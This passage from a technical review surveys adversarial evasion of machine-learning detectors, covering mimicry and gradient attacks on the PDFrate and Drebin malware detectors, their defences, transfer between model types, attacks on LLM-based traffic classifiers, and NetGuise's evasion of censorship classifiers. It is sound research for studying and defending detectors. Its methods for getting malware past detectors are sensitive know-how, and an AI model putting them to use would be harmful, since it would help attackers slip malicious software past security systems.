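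The FTC attacker chose files in the same way, but the local and real scores were almost identical. Šrndić and Laskov found this surprising, because the local forest used only 135 of the 202 features and random-forest training involves a lot of randomness. However, much of the random variation between trees should average out over 1,000 trees, and the missing features were mostly unimportant. Predicting PDFrate's score therefore required the right data but not an exact copy of the trees.

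The GD-KDE attackers had no comparable estimate, because a support vector machine's score is a distance and PDFrate's is a share of votes. But their local results were also too optimistic. GD-KDE moved every file well into the region that the surrogate support vector machine classified as benign, and Šrndić and Laskov think it very likely that the attack would have succeeded every time if PDFrate had used that classifier. About a third of the trees in PDFrate's actual forest still voted "malicious" on the median file.

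### Retraining on an expected attack

When they designed PDFrate, Smutz and Stavrou considered an attacker who knows which features matter most to the forest and sets them to random values typical of benign files. As a defence, they proposed altering some of the malicious training files in the same way. Šrndić and Laskov tested this defence on a local forest trained on the Contagio files.

Šrndić and Laskov first checked whether the attack the developers had prepared for was realistic. Changing up to ten of the most important features directly in the lists of numbers greatly reduced the forest's accuracy, much as the developers had reported. Trying to make the same changes in real PDF files was largely ineffective. Only five of the ten features could be edited, and each edit also changed other features. Changing one or two features had some effect, but further changes did not help.

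Retraining worked well against the random-value attack it was designed for. It gave no protection against the mimicry attack from FTC, and the forest's accuracy on that attack stayed below 10%. When Šrndić and Laskov instead added mimicry examples to the training data, the forest could detect mimicry again.

They conclude that retraining is effective against any attack the defender correctly anticipates, but they consider such foresight unrealistic. Their evidence that retraining is effective comes from only two attacks, and they did not test whether a forest retrained on mimicry would detect GD-KDE files. Training on one attack might offer some protection against the other, because both move malicious files towards benign ones. But the failure of training on random values shows that a defender cannot count on this protection.

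### Flagging files on which the trees disagree

Smutz and Stavrou responded with a defence that does not require the defender to predict the attack. They noticed that the trees in the forest usually classify an ordinary file the same way, whether benign or malicious, but that their votes were split on most of the altered files, which gave those files unusual scores. Each tree is trained on a different sample of files and features, so the votes tend to split on files unlike anything in the training data.

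Their method, called mutual agreement analysis, measures the agreement as

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|,

where v is the share of trees that vote "malicious". If 80% of the trees vote "malicious", the agreement is 0.6, and if 49% do, it is only 0.02. When the agreement is below a chosen limit, the detector labels the file "uncertain", and the operator can examine it by other means. Smutz and Stavrou mostly used a limit of 0.5, which makes every file with a score between 25% and 75% uncertain. For an attacker who wants the file labelled benign, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold from 50% to 25%.

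With this rule, PDFrate labelled 2% of the mimicry files benign in F, 7% in FC, 10% in FT and 33% in FTC. For GD-KDE, it labelled 7% benign in F and 4% in FT. It labelled almost all the other files uncertain and only a handful malicious. The defence was least effective against the attacker with both the training data and the right type of model, although that attacker still failed two times out of three.

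Adjusting the limit can reduce the number of uncertain files, but more attacks are then missed. Smutz and Stavrou tried several values with the forest trained on university data. They used the mimicry files prepared for the Contagio forest as the attack files, and 12,000 documents from VirusTotal, half of them malicious, as the ordinary files.

| Minimum agreement | Uncertain scores | Attack files labelled benign | Ordinary files labelled uncertain |
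|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 84% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45–55% | 69% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 40–60% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 35–65% | 12% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 25–75% | 7% | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 10–90% | 0% | 22.6% |

A fairly narrow band provides most of the benefit because the scores of these attack files cluster just below 50%. An attacker with a better copy of the target could produce files with lower scores, and a narrow band would catch fewer of them.

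Whether the extra inspections are worthwhile depends on the mix of files. Smutz and Stavrou tested the Contagio forest on 100,000 documents from a network monitor, of which 273 were malicious. It labelled 1,630 documents uncertain, and only 19 of these were malicious. All 19 scored above 50%, so an ordinary threshold would also have caught them, and the extra inspections found no additional malware. They might have found some if someone had been trying to evade the detector. On the VirusTotal files, where malware was far more common, the forest trained on university data scored 215 of the 6,000 malicious files below 50% but labelled 120 of those uncertain.

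False alarms fell sharply when the developers retrained the detector on uncertain files. They took a separate set of 10,000 documents, found the 200 that scored above 25% and added these to the Contagio training data with the correct labels. The number of benign documents labelled uncertain in the main test fell from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 documents reduced it only slightly further, to 182.

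In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, Šrndić (2017) calls the method relatively effective except in FTC, but doubts that the number of uncertain labels would stay so low. Ordinary PDF files change as new software produces them, and the trees may disagree more about newer files. He also objects that Smutz and Stavrou split their documents at random instead of by date. This is a fair criticism of the retraining experiment, in which the added files and the test files came from the same period, but it does not apply to the original figure of 1,611, because the Contagio forest had not been trained on any documents from that network.

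The VirusTotal files cover the 12 months after the developers last retrained the forest on university data. The number of benign files it labelled uncertain varied from month to month without a clear rise. The Contagio forest, whose training data were nearly three years older, labelled about 6% of the benign files uncertain, compared with just under 3% for the newer forest. But the Contagio forest was also trained on far fewer documents, so its age may not explain the difference.

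### Disagreement among support vector machines

Smutz and Stavrou also tested whether disagreement among classifiers could protect the type of model that GD-KDE was designed to attack. A single support vector machine estimated, on average, only an 8.9% probability that the GD-KDE files were malicious. They then trained 100 support vector machines on random subsets of the features and counted their votes. The best of these ensembles labelled only 3 of the 100 files from F and 8 of those from FT as benign, and it labelled 7 of 100 ordinary benign files as uncertain.

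The protection depended heavily on how many features each machine received. With 10% of the features each, the ensemble labelled 99 of the F files and 92 of the FT files either uncertain or malicious. With 12.5%, those numbers dropped to 5 and 1. With 5%, the ensemble caught nearly all the attacks but labelled only 2 of 100 benign files as benign. Giving each machine a different sample of the training files, instead of different features, stopped none of the attacks.

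The GD-KDE files in this experiment were computed against a single support vector machine, so the attacker was again targeting the wrong model. Smutz and Stavrou argue that an ensemble makes this kind of attack infeasible because it has no single predictable boundary. However, each of the 100 machines has a gradient, and an attacker who knew about the ensemble could follow the gradient of their average score. The 2015 experiments did not test such an attack, so they show only that the ensemble resists attacks transferred from a single machine.

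### Attacks that leave the trees in agreement

Disagreement among trees is useful only if the features reveal something unusual. Smutz and Stavrou also tested three kinds of reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content in a benign PDF. Even with the uncertain label, the Contagio forest labelled 77%, 93% and 30% of these files benign. The forest trained on university data labelled no files benign for two of the kinds, but it labelled 81% benign for the other. In that kind, the benign document contains a complete malicious PDF in a compressed section that PDFrate does not unpack. When they extracted the hidden document, the two forests gave it scores of 97.6% and 100%.

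Later defences use more than the number of votes. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that compares the combination of outputs from the individual trees with the combinations for a reference set of examples. If the nearest match is too far away, the detector flags the file and can decline to classify it. Two files with the same share of malicious votes can therefore be treated differently if the votes came from different trees. *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani) addresses the same problem in detectors that monitor a car's internal network and must give warnings in real time.

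## Direct comparisons on Android malware detectors

PDFrate's random forest has no usable gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov could not test an attack computed for that type of model. The Android malware detector Drebin is easier to study because its standard version is a linear support vector machine. An attacker who knows this can train a linear surrogate and read the most useful changes to an app directly from its weights.

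### Five attackers against Drebin

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* compared five attackers on Drebin in 2017.

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does to the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | Nothing | Leaves it unchanged |
| Obfuscation | Nothing | Runs it through DexGuard, a commercial tool that makes code harder to read |
| Mimicry | The features | Changes first the features whose frequency differs most between malware and benign apps |
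| Limited knowledge | The features and the learning algorithm | Changes first the features with the largest weights in a surrogate |
| Perfect knowledge | The trained classifier | Changes first the features with the largest true weights |

The researchers drew 60,000 apps at random from a collection of about 127,000. They trained the detector on half of them and gave the other half to the mimicry and limited-knowledge attackers as surrogate data. They repeated this ten times and measured detection at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign apps.

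The limited-knowledge attacker differs from the mimicry attacker only in knowing the learning algorithm. Both have the same data, may edit the same features and get no feedback from the target, so comparing them measures the value of knowing the model type. Mimicry was less effective, as the researchers had expected, but they show the size of the difference only in plotted curves. Both attackers had better data than attackers could normally get, because it came from the same collection as the defender's.

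Extensive changes made without regard to the detector did little to evade it. The researchers tested seven DexGuard techniques and combinations on about 1,500 malicious apps, mostly from other collections, and the detection rate never fell below 90%. Even when DexGuard encrypted most of the code, it left the manifest largely intact. This file, which declares an app's components and permissions, supplies many of Drebin's features. By contrast, the attacker with perfect knowledge reduced the standard model's detection rate to 60% by changing only two features.

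### Capping the weights

The study also introduced Sec-SVM, a hardened model trained like the standard one except that no weight may exceed a fixed limit. Its largest weight was about 0.5 on average, compared with 2.5 in the standard model. Sec-SVM detected slightly less unaltered malware than the best model tested, which caught over 96%. However, the attacker with perfect knowledge had to change 15 features to lower Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%. The researchers call this an improvement of about ten times, though the increase from two features to 15 is 7.5 times.

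Limiting how much any one change can lower an app's score slows a tailored attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that a malicious app scores 3.9 above the detection threshold. In the standard model, one possible change lowers the score by 2.5, another by 1.5 and the rest by 0.3 each. An attacker who knows the weights can evade detection with the two large changes. If the hardened model limits the effect of each change to 0.5, the same attacker needs at least eight changes.

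A mimicry attacker chooses changes by how common the features are in benign apps, and may not reach the two important features until late. If the first eight changes are all minor, they lower the standard model's score by only 2.4, and the app passes at the ninth change. Against the hardened model, the same eight changes are enough. With the cap, the tailored attack needs four times as many changes and mimicry needs one fewer.

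In the extreme case, every weight has the same size and the order of the changes no longer matters. The attacker only needs to know which features count as benign and which as malicious, and can usually infer this from their frequencies. Knowing the exact weights then adds almost nothing. This fits the experiments, where Sec-SVM improved security most against the attackers with limited and perfect knowledge.

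Sec-SVM also gave larger weights to features typical of malware than to features typical of benign apps, so the best attack on it mostly removed features, whereas attacks on the standard model mostly added them. Removing features is riskier than adding them, so the count of 15 changes may understate the extra work needed to evade Sec-SVM.

No cap protects against mimicry that changes very many features. The researchers found that the altered malware then had nearly the same feature frequencies as benign apps, even though the attacker could not remove anything from the manifest. A classifier uses only the features, so if altered malware and benign apps had exactly the same distribution of features, one that flags 1% of benign apps would catch 1% of the malware, whatever type of classifier it is. The researchers therefore blame the choice of features for this weakness. They doubt that an attacker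 could make so many changes to a real app without breaking it or leaving traces, but their own mimicry and tailored attacks altered only lists of features.

### Mimicry and gradient attacks on neural networks

*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compares mimicry with a wider range of tailored attacks on neural networks. The mimicry attacker alters the malware to resemble each of one, ten or 30 benign apps separately, tries each altered version on the target and keeps one that passes. The other attackers have the complete model and use projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient as GD-KDE does but has no density term. PGD-ℓ1 changes the single most promising feature at each step, while PGD-ℓ∞ moves all features by the same amount. iMaxMA, a mixture of attacks, runs three versions of PGD, keeps the most damaging result and repeats from there, for five rounds in total.

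Three of the defended detectors use adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data:

- AT-rFGSM trains on malware altered with PGD-ℓ∞.
- AT-MaxMA trains on the most damaging result of three PGD attacks.
- PAD-SMA adds a second network that flags inputs unlike ordinary apps. Both of its networks train on an attack that chooses the best of three PGD steps each time.

The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded each detector on Malscan, a collection of about 23,000 apps from 2011 to 2018. These percentages include the malware that the detectors missed before any attack, which was less than 2%.

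| Attack | Undefended | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, 1 benign app | 51 | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| Mimicry, 10 benign apps | 83 | 51 | 39 | 40 |
| Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 93 | 60 | 48 | 46 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 100 | <1 | <1 | <1 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 100 | 94 | 28 | 15 |
| iMaxMA | 100 | 98 | 53 | 17 |

Which attack works best depends on the defence. The gradient attacks in the table always evaded the undefended network, but mimicry with 30 benign apps evaded PAD-SMA far more often than any of them did. On a second dataset, based on Drebin's, the same mimicry attack evaded PAD-SMA 26% of the time, while iMaxMA did so only 11% of the time.

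Much of mimicry's success came from repeated attempts. Copying one benign app got 51% of the malware past the undefended network. After ten attempts, the network still caught 17% of the malware, though it would have caught fewer than one malicious app in 1,000 if the attempts were independent. Some malware apparently remains recognisable whichever benign app the attacker copies, so later attempts add less than earlier ones.

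The gradient attackers in this comparison knew every parameter, while the mimicry attacker knew the features and could test up to 30 versions on the target. Neither had a limit on the number of changes. PGD could add and remove features, but several other gradient attacks in the study could only add them. The results therefore compare a fully informed attacker with one who has queries and benign apps, and provide little evidence of what knowing the model type is worth by itself.

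### What training on gradient attacks does to mimicry

Training on a gradient attack gave partial protection against mimicry and less protection against a different gradient attack. AT-rFGSM almost completely stopped PGD-ℓ∞, the attack it was trained on, and reduced the success rate of mimicry with 30 benign apps from 93% to 60%. PGD-ℓ1 still succeeded 94% of the time.

Some of this improvement probably came from the defended detectors flagging apps more readily. On Malscan, the undefended network wrongly flagged 2.7% of benign apps, AT-rFGSM 5.5%, and AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA nearly 9% each. The Drebin study avoided this problem by comparing models at the same false-positive rate. If Li and colleagues had done the same, the defences would probably have looked somewhat weaker.

 

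Li and colleagues also tried to strengthen PAD-SMA against mimicry on the Drebin collection, where it had caught 74% of the malware disguised with 30 benign apps. Giving altered malware more weight in training raised this to 85%, but on ordinary apps the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from about 90% to 78%. Ten further rounds of training on mimicry examples raised detection to 84%, but also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary apps. About one disguised app in six still evaded the detector after this training, whereas retraining a PDF detector on mimicry had restored its ability to recognise it.

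Knowing about a second detector mattered much less for mimicry than for the gradient attacks. One such detector, KDE, checks whether an app produces the same kind of internal activity in the network as ordinary apps do. On the Drebin collection, a mixture of gradient attacks evaded it 4% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check, and almost always when the attacker did. Without that knowledge, the mixture made large changes that the check easily detected. Another mixture, which stopped as soon as the main network was fooled, succeeded 68% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check. Mimicry with 30 benign apps succeeded 89% of the time without knowledge of the check and 84% with it.

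### Stronger gradient attacks

Mimicry lost its lead over gradient attacks on PAD-SMA in a later test. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested versions of the same four detectors on Malscan in 2025. They tuned each gradient attack to each defence and ran it for 10,000 steps, compared with at most a few hundred in Li and colleagues' tests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no limit on the number of changes.

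| Attack | Undefended | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 99.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 67.2 |
| CW | 100 | 68.4 | 65.4 | 36.8 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 100 | 80.0 | 32.8 | 69.1 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 100 | 89.2 | 91.8 | 79.9 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 100 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 75.5 |
| σ-binary | 100 | 99.5 | 96.6 | 94.6 |

PGD-ℓ∞ evaded PAD-SMA less than 1% of the time in 2023, but 75.5% of the time in the later test. The earlier result therefore reflects how the researchers ran the attack more than the strength of the defence. Mimicry still beat some tailored attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's CW, which looks for the smallest change measured by straight-line distance.

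Part of the improvement came from a better way of rounding fractional feature values to 0 or 1. The older methods round every feature separately, by a fixed cut-off or at random. The new method rounds one feature at a time, starting with the one the attack changed most, and stops once the detector labels the app benign. This raised CW's success rate on the undefended network from 49% with the better of the older methods to 100%. With the older rounding, mimicry would have looked twice as effective as CW.

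σ-binary, the strongest attack in the table, combines this rounding with a search for as few changes as possible. Its results with limited changes show what the defences achieve.

| Detector | Success with up to 10 changes | Success with up to 50 changes | Median changes when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51% | 92% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23% | 65% | 30 |
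| PAD-SMA | 36% | 90% | 13 |

Hardening forced σ-binary, the tailored attack, to make more changes but seldom stopped it. Its final success rate fell by about five percentage points between the undefended network and PAD-SMA, while mimicry's fell by 33. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute mimicry's difficulties to PAD-SMA's second network, which is good at recognising heavily altered apps. An attacker who has that network can account for it when computing the changes.

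This comparison is also unequal. The gradient attackers had full knowledge of both networks, while the mimicry attacker could make queries and copied an unstated number of benign apps. PAD-SMA also flagged 10.4% of benign apps, compared with 3.1% for the undefended network. Still, the study shows that a well-run tailored attack needs few changes and that mimicry does almost as well against an undefended network when changes are unlimited.

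### Altered apps that still run

Keeping the number of changes small matters in practice if changes easily break an app. Li and colleagues rebuilt altered apps and tested 100 from each collection with Monkey, a tool that performs random actions such as pressing buttons.

| Collection | Working before the attack | After mimicry | After iMaxMA | After the stepwise mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 80 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
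| Malscan | 76 | 58 | 65 | 64 |

Neither kind of attack was consistently safer, perhaps because the same software made the edits for both. The test may also have missed some damage. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) point out that malicious code often runs in the background, where random button presses may not trigger it. They compare the system functions an app calls before and after the changes, and argue that weaker tests have led researchers to overestimate the success of attacks.

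Scano and colleagues are especially critical of attacks that transplant whole blocks of code from benign apps. The blocks add many unintended features, and the altered app often cannot be rebuilt. Mimicry attacks on real apps have this problem, but tailored attacks can have it too. The attack in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, for example, uses the detector's gradient to choose which code to take from benign apps. Their own attack instead makes small edits to the parts of an app that most influence the target, and they report that this roughly halved detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

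*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a robustness competition that limits attacks to 100 feature changes in each of two tracks. In one, the attacks alter lists of features, and every detector must flag no more than 1% of benign apps. In the other, an attacker who knows neither the model nor its features edits the apps themselves. The shared limit makes the results easier to compare, but a difference between the tracks would not measure the value of knowledge alone, because the second attacker both knows less and has to produce a working app.

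## Experiments on transfer between model types

The experiments on PDFrate and Drebin each used one or two types of surrogate against a fixed target, so we can learn little from them about other pairings. To cover many pairings, researchers build a transfer matrix. They train several types of model, craft altered inputs on each one and test those inputs against every type. Each row of the matrix is a type of surrogate, each column is a type of target, and each cell gives the share of altered inputs that the target misclassifies. The surrogate and target have the same type on the diagonal, so if matching the target's type helps an attacker, the diagonal cell should be the highest in its column.

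As with PDFrate, the comparison should be between the matching attack and the best attack available without knowing the model type. In a transfer matrix, the best such attack uses the surrogate that works fairly well against every likely target, so the benefit of matching may be small even if some mismatched surrogates fail badly. The surrogate and target in each diagonal cell should also be trained separately. If they are the same trained model, the cell measures the value of having that model rather than of knowing its type.

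### Early matrices

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five types of model to recognise handwritten digits and altered images to fool each one. The five included logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, and a nearest-neighbours classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images closest to it. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each target misclassified.

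| Surrogate | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 38 | 23 | 64 | 79 | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 92 | 91 | 87 | 11 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 37 | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Decision tree | 1 | 12 | 9 | 89 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 12 | 43 | 82 | 83 | 42 |

Against every target, the surrogate of the same type did best. Its lead over the next best surrogate was 49 points for logistic regression, 31 for nearest neighbours, 26 for the neural network, 9 for the support vector machine and only 2 for the decision tree. Attacks built on any of the surrogates fooled the tree at least 79% of the time, so an attacker had little reason to find out that the target was a tree.

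If all five model types were equally likely, an attacker who always matched the target's type would succeed 72% of the time. One who knew nothing about the target and always used logistic regression would succeed 57% of the time. By that measure, knowing the type was worth 15 percentage points.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each type of surrogate needed its own attack. Papernot and colleagues used gradients to attack the neural network and logistic regression, but for the decision tree they searched for a nearby leaf with a different label. This search changes only the features that separate the two leaves, which may be why images crafted on the tree rarely fooled other models.

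Demontis and colleagues later varied the complexity of each model as well as its type. They trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of linear models, support vector machines and neural networks on handwritten digits and Drebin's Android data, then attacked each model with examples crafted on the others. They found that attacks transferred better from simpler surrogates and that weakly regularised targets tended to be easier to fool. Differences between two models of the same type could therefore matter as much to the attacker as the type itself.

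Suciu and colleagues used their FAIL model mainly to study poisoning, but they also reran an earlier evasion attack with limits on what the attacker knew and could change. The attack was less effective under these limits than its original evaluation had suggested. A matrix that varies only the algorithm covers one of FAIL's four dimensions.

### Defended and undefended image models

More recent matrices often compare neural networks with one another and show how much it matters whether the networks were hardened against attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) report the largest in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine attacks with 181 image models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The models classified photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).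 The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, and could not query the target.

Fenaux and colleagues lacked the resources to use every defended model as a surrogate, so they ranked these models by how well each withstood an attacker with full access, and picked the weakest, the median and the strongest. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rate, averaged over the nine attacks.

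| Dataset | Target | Undefended surrogate | Median defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.43 | 20.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.54 | 9.00 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.21 | 8.16 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.70 | 4.22 |

Matching the target's defence status helped in all four rows. It more than tripled the average damage to defended CIFAR-10 models, though this was still small compared with the damage to undefended models.

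The difference was larger for the most damaging attacks, which are the ones an attacker would use. With undefended surrogates, the most damaging attack on defended CIFAR-10 models was OPS, which added 4.61 points. With the median defended surrogate, it was VNI-FGSM, which added 17.19 points but only 3.40 with undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended surrogates, made defended models look much safer than they were.

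How robust the defended surrogate was made little difference to its success against other models. Fenaux and colleagues drew one defended CIFAR-10 model from each tenth of the ranking and ran all nine attacks from it. For every attack, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and this success was between −0.5 and 0.5. An attacker needed a defended surrogate but had no clear reason to look for a particularly robust one.

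The LGV attack was an exception to the rule about matching. With the strongest defended surrogate, it raised the error of undefended CIFAR-10 models by 89.50 points, almost as much as with undefended surrogates. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, without accounting for the surrogate's defence. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this training removes the defence. If so, an attacker can use it to make a mismatched surrogate roughly match the target.

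### What disclosing a defence costs

If attackers gain so much by matching, a defender might do better to keep the defence secret. Fenaux and colleagues tested this with a game in which the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. They compared a version in which neither player sees the other's choice with one in which the defender announces its choice first. The table below gives the target's total error rate under VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, including errors it would make without an attack.

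| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose that the defender keeps the choice secret and uses an undefended model with probability q. An attacker with a defended surrogate can then expect an error rate of

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q,

and an attacker with an undefended surrogate can expect

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q.

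The defender does best at q = 0.215, where both surrogates produce the same error rate, 36.07%. A defender who had to announce a single model would choose the defended one, and the attacker would respond with a defended surrogate, producing an error rate of 36.41%. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

The same calculation shows why the loss is so small. The loss is q times 1.57. The 1.57 is how many more points a defended surrogate scores against a defended target than against an undefended one. The defender can rarely risk deploying an undefended model, because an attacker who guessed correctly would do enormous damage. The attacker can therefore usually assume that the model is defended, and in this example should use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time.

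Across all nine attacks and both datasets, disclosure raised the error rate by at most 1.04 points, and in seven of the 18 cases there was no increase. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the increase was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. If the defender announced only the optimal odds, the attacker's best response would yield the same error rate as secrecy does. Fenaux and colleagues do not allow such an announcement in their game.

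The small benefit of keeping the model type secret can come from the target's higher accuracy without an attack rather than from a less effective attack. Without any attack, undefended ImageNet models misclassified 24.22% of images and defended ones 28.34%. VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate raised these error rates by 10.62 and 8.07 percentage points, respectively. The attack therefore did more harm to the undefended models, which still had a slightly lower error rate under attack only because they made fewer mistakes to begin with.

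Similarly, a large gap between matching and mismatched surrogates makes knowing the model type valuable to an attacker only if the type is hard to guess. If nearly every detector on the market used boosted trees, attackers would prepare for them without being told, and a vendor that confirmed using them would give away little.

### Identical attacks on different traffic classifiers

Some security researchers now use large language models to detect network intrusions. Their software converts each connection record into a short text, and the model outputs a label such as "normal" or the name of a kind of attack. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested whether attacks from a conventional surrogate, XGBoost, would transfer to such systems. The targets were seven language models, a neural network and LightGBM, which also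 builds boosted trees. The attack changed only features that the sender controls directly, such as the number of packets sent, and every target received the same altered records.

The table gives the percentage of correctly classified records that each target misclassified after the attack. The attack estimates the surrogate's gradient by changing each feature slightly.

| Dataset | Language models, average | LightGBM | Neural network |
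|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6 | 32.0 | 0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1 | 47.8 | 22.2 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8 | 44.1 | 3.9 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

LightGBM, the same type of model as the surrogate, was the easiest target on three datasets, but on RT-IoT2022 the attack fooled the language models about seven times as often as it fooled LightGBM. Agreement with the surrogate on unaltered records was a poor guide to how well the attack transferred to other types of model. The neural network gave the same label as the surrogate on 81% to 88% of these records and the language models on only 25% to 68%, yet the neural network was the hardest target on every dataset.

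A near-perfect match between the surrogate and the target helped one kind of attack. Besides the gradient-based attack, Li ran a greedy one that repeatedly changes the single feature that most fools the surrogate. On RT-IoT2022, the greedy attack fooled the language models only 0.5% of the time. On CIC-IDS-2018, where LightGBM and the surrogate agreed on 98% of records, it fooled LightGBM 63% of the time and beat the gradient-based attack. Changes fitted closely to one model seem to work only on a near copy of it, while changes spread over many features seem to depend less on the match.

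To check whether the results depended on XGBoost, Li repeated the attack with a neural network and with logistic regression as surrogates, using eight combinations of dataset and language model. The average success rates were almost identical, at 50.1% for XGBoost, 49.6% for the neural network and 50.5% for logistic regression, but some individual results differed widely. Against one language model on RT-IoT2022, XGBoost succeeded 59% of the time and logistic regression 40%. Against another on NSL-KDD, logistic regression succeeded 42% of the time and XGBoost 30%. An attacker who could not query the target would not know which surrogate to choose. None of the surrogates was a language model, so the comparison does not measure how much matching the target's model type would have helped.

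Much of the success against language models may not have come from the surrogate. On RT-IoT2022, Li's attack succeeded against one language model 61% of the time, and random changes of the same size succeeded 45% of the time. When Li presented the same records to the model in a different text format, the random changes did slightly better than the attack. Li's attack starts from a random change. If gradient estimation worked as badly on XGBoost here as it did for Rajhans and Khawarev, the attack may have moved some records little from that starting point.

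Li's success rates also count any wrong label as a success, so they do not strictly measure evasion. Successes include harmless connections labelled as attacks, one kind of attack mistaken for another, and replies that match no label. The attack altered only lists of features, so some altered records may not correspond to any possible connection. Rounding packet counts and similar features to whole numbers reduced the success rate on NSL-KDD by about a quarter when the permitted changes were large.

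*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) alters the packets of blocked traffic so that a censor's classifier labels it as a particular permitted application. The classifier sees only the sizes, directions and timing of at most the first 30 packets. NetGuise learns from local surrogate classifiers and is then used against classifiers it has not seen and does not query. It also uses mimicry, selecting a real example of the permitted traffic that it can approximate by padding and delaying packets, since it cannot shrink them or send them early.

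NetGuise's success depended heavily on how much of the traffic it could see before acting. When it knew the whole opening sequence in advance, it reached the chosen label 82.0% of the time on the VANT dataset and 81.8% on UTMobileNet. When it had to commit to each packet before seeing the next, the rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Wu and colleagues treat the first setting as an upper limit and the second as the realistic test. The best earlier method reached 15.5% and 4.1% in the second setting, so NetGuise's improvement over it was far smaller than the gain from knowing the later packets.

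### Shared architecture, shared defence or shared base model

An attacker who knows that the target is a neural network might also want to know its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how much it helps an attacker if the surrogate shares the target's architecture with how much it helps if the surrogate shares its defence, here adversarial training. They used 500 images that all the models classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. The table shows how often a standard gradient attack from various surrogates fooled a hardened ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

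| Surrogate | Same architecture | Same kind of defence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Yes | No | 0.4% |
| Hardened ConvNeXt-B | No | Yes | 6.8% |
| Hardened Swin-B | No | Yes | 7.0% |
| Hardened ViT-B | No | Yes | 7.4% |
| The target itself | Yes | Yes | 32.2% |

Surrogates with the target's defence but a different architecture succeeded at least 17 times as often as one with the target's architecture but no defence. The rates are low because the target resists most attacks, and even an attacker with full access to it succeeds only 32.2% of the time. The hardened surrogates reached more than a fifth of that rate, and the ordinary ResNet-50 reached about a hundredth. The comparison does not include a separately trained ResNet-50 with the same defence, so it does not show how much matching the architecture adds once the defence matches.

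Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each model was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of hardened models overlapped with each other, but the maps of ordinary models had almost nothing in common with each other or with those of hardened models. This fits the gradient-alignment formula, in which an attack transfers better the more the surrogate and target respond to the same changes.

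Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between hardened versions of a model than from the original model to its hardened versions. They tested four systems that answer questions about images, identical except for the component that processes the image. One used CLIP, a publicly available model, and the other three used versions of CLIP with the same architecture that other researchers had hardened by further training. Attacks crafted on the original CLIP fooled the hardened systems at most 0.6% of the time, while attacks crafted on one hardened version fooled the other two between 6.0% and 11.8% of the time. Even attackers with access to the target itself succeeded only about 13% to 14% of the time.

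Ordinary further training, known as fine-tuning, gives much less protection. Companies often take a public speech recognition model, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked such private models using only the public models they came from. The study covers three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic) and four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper. The attack added faint noise that never exceeded about 4.5% of the recording's typical amplitude.

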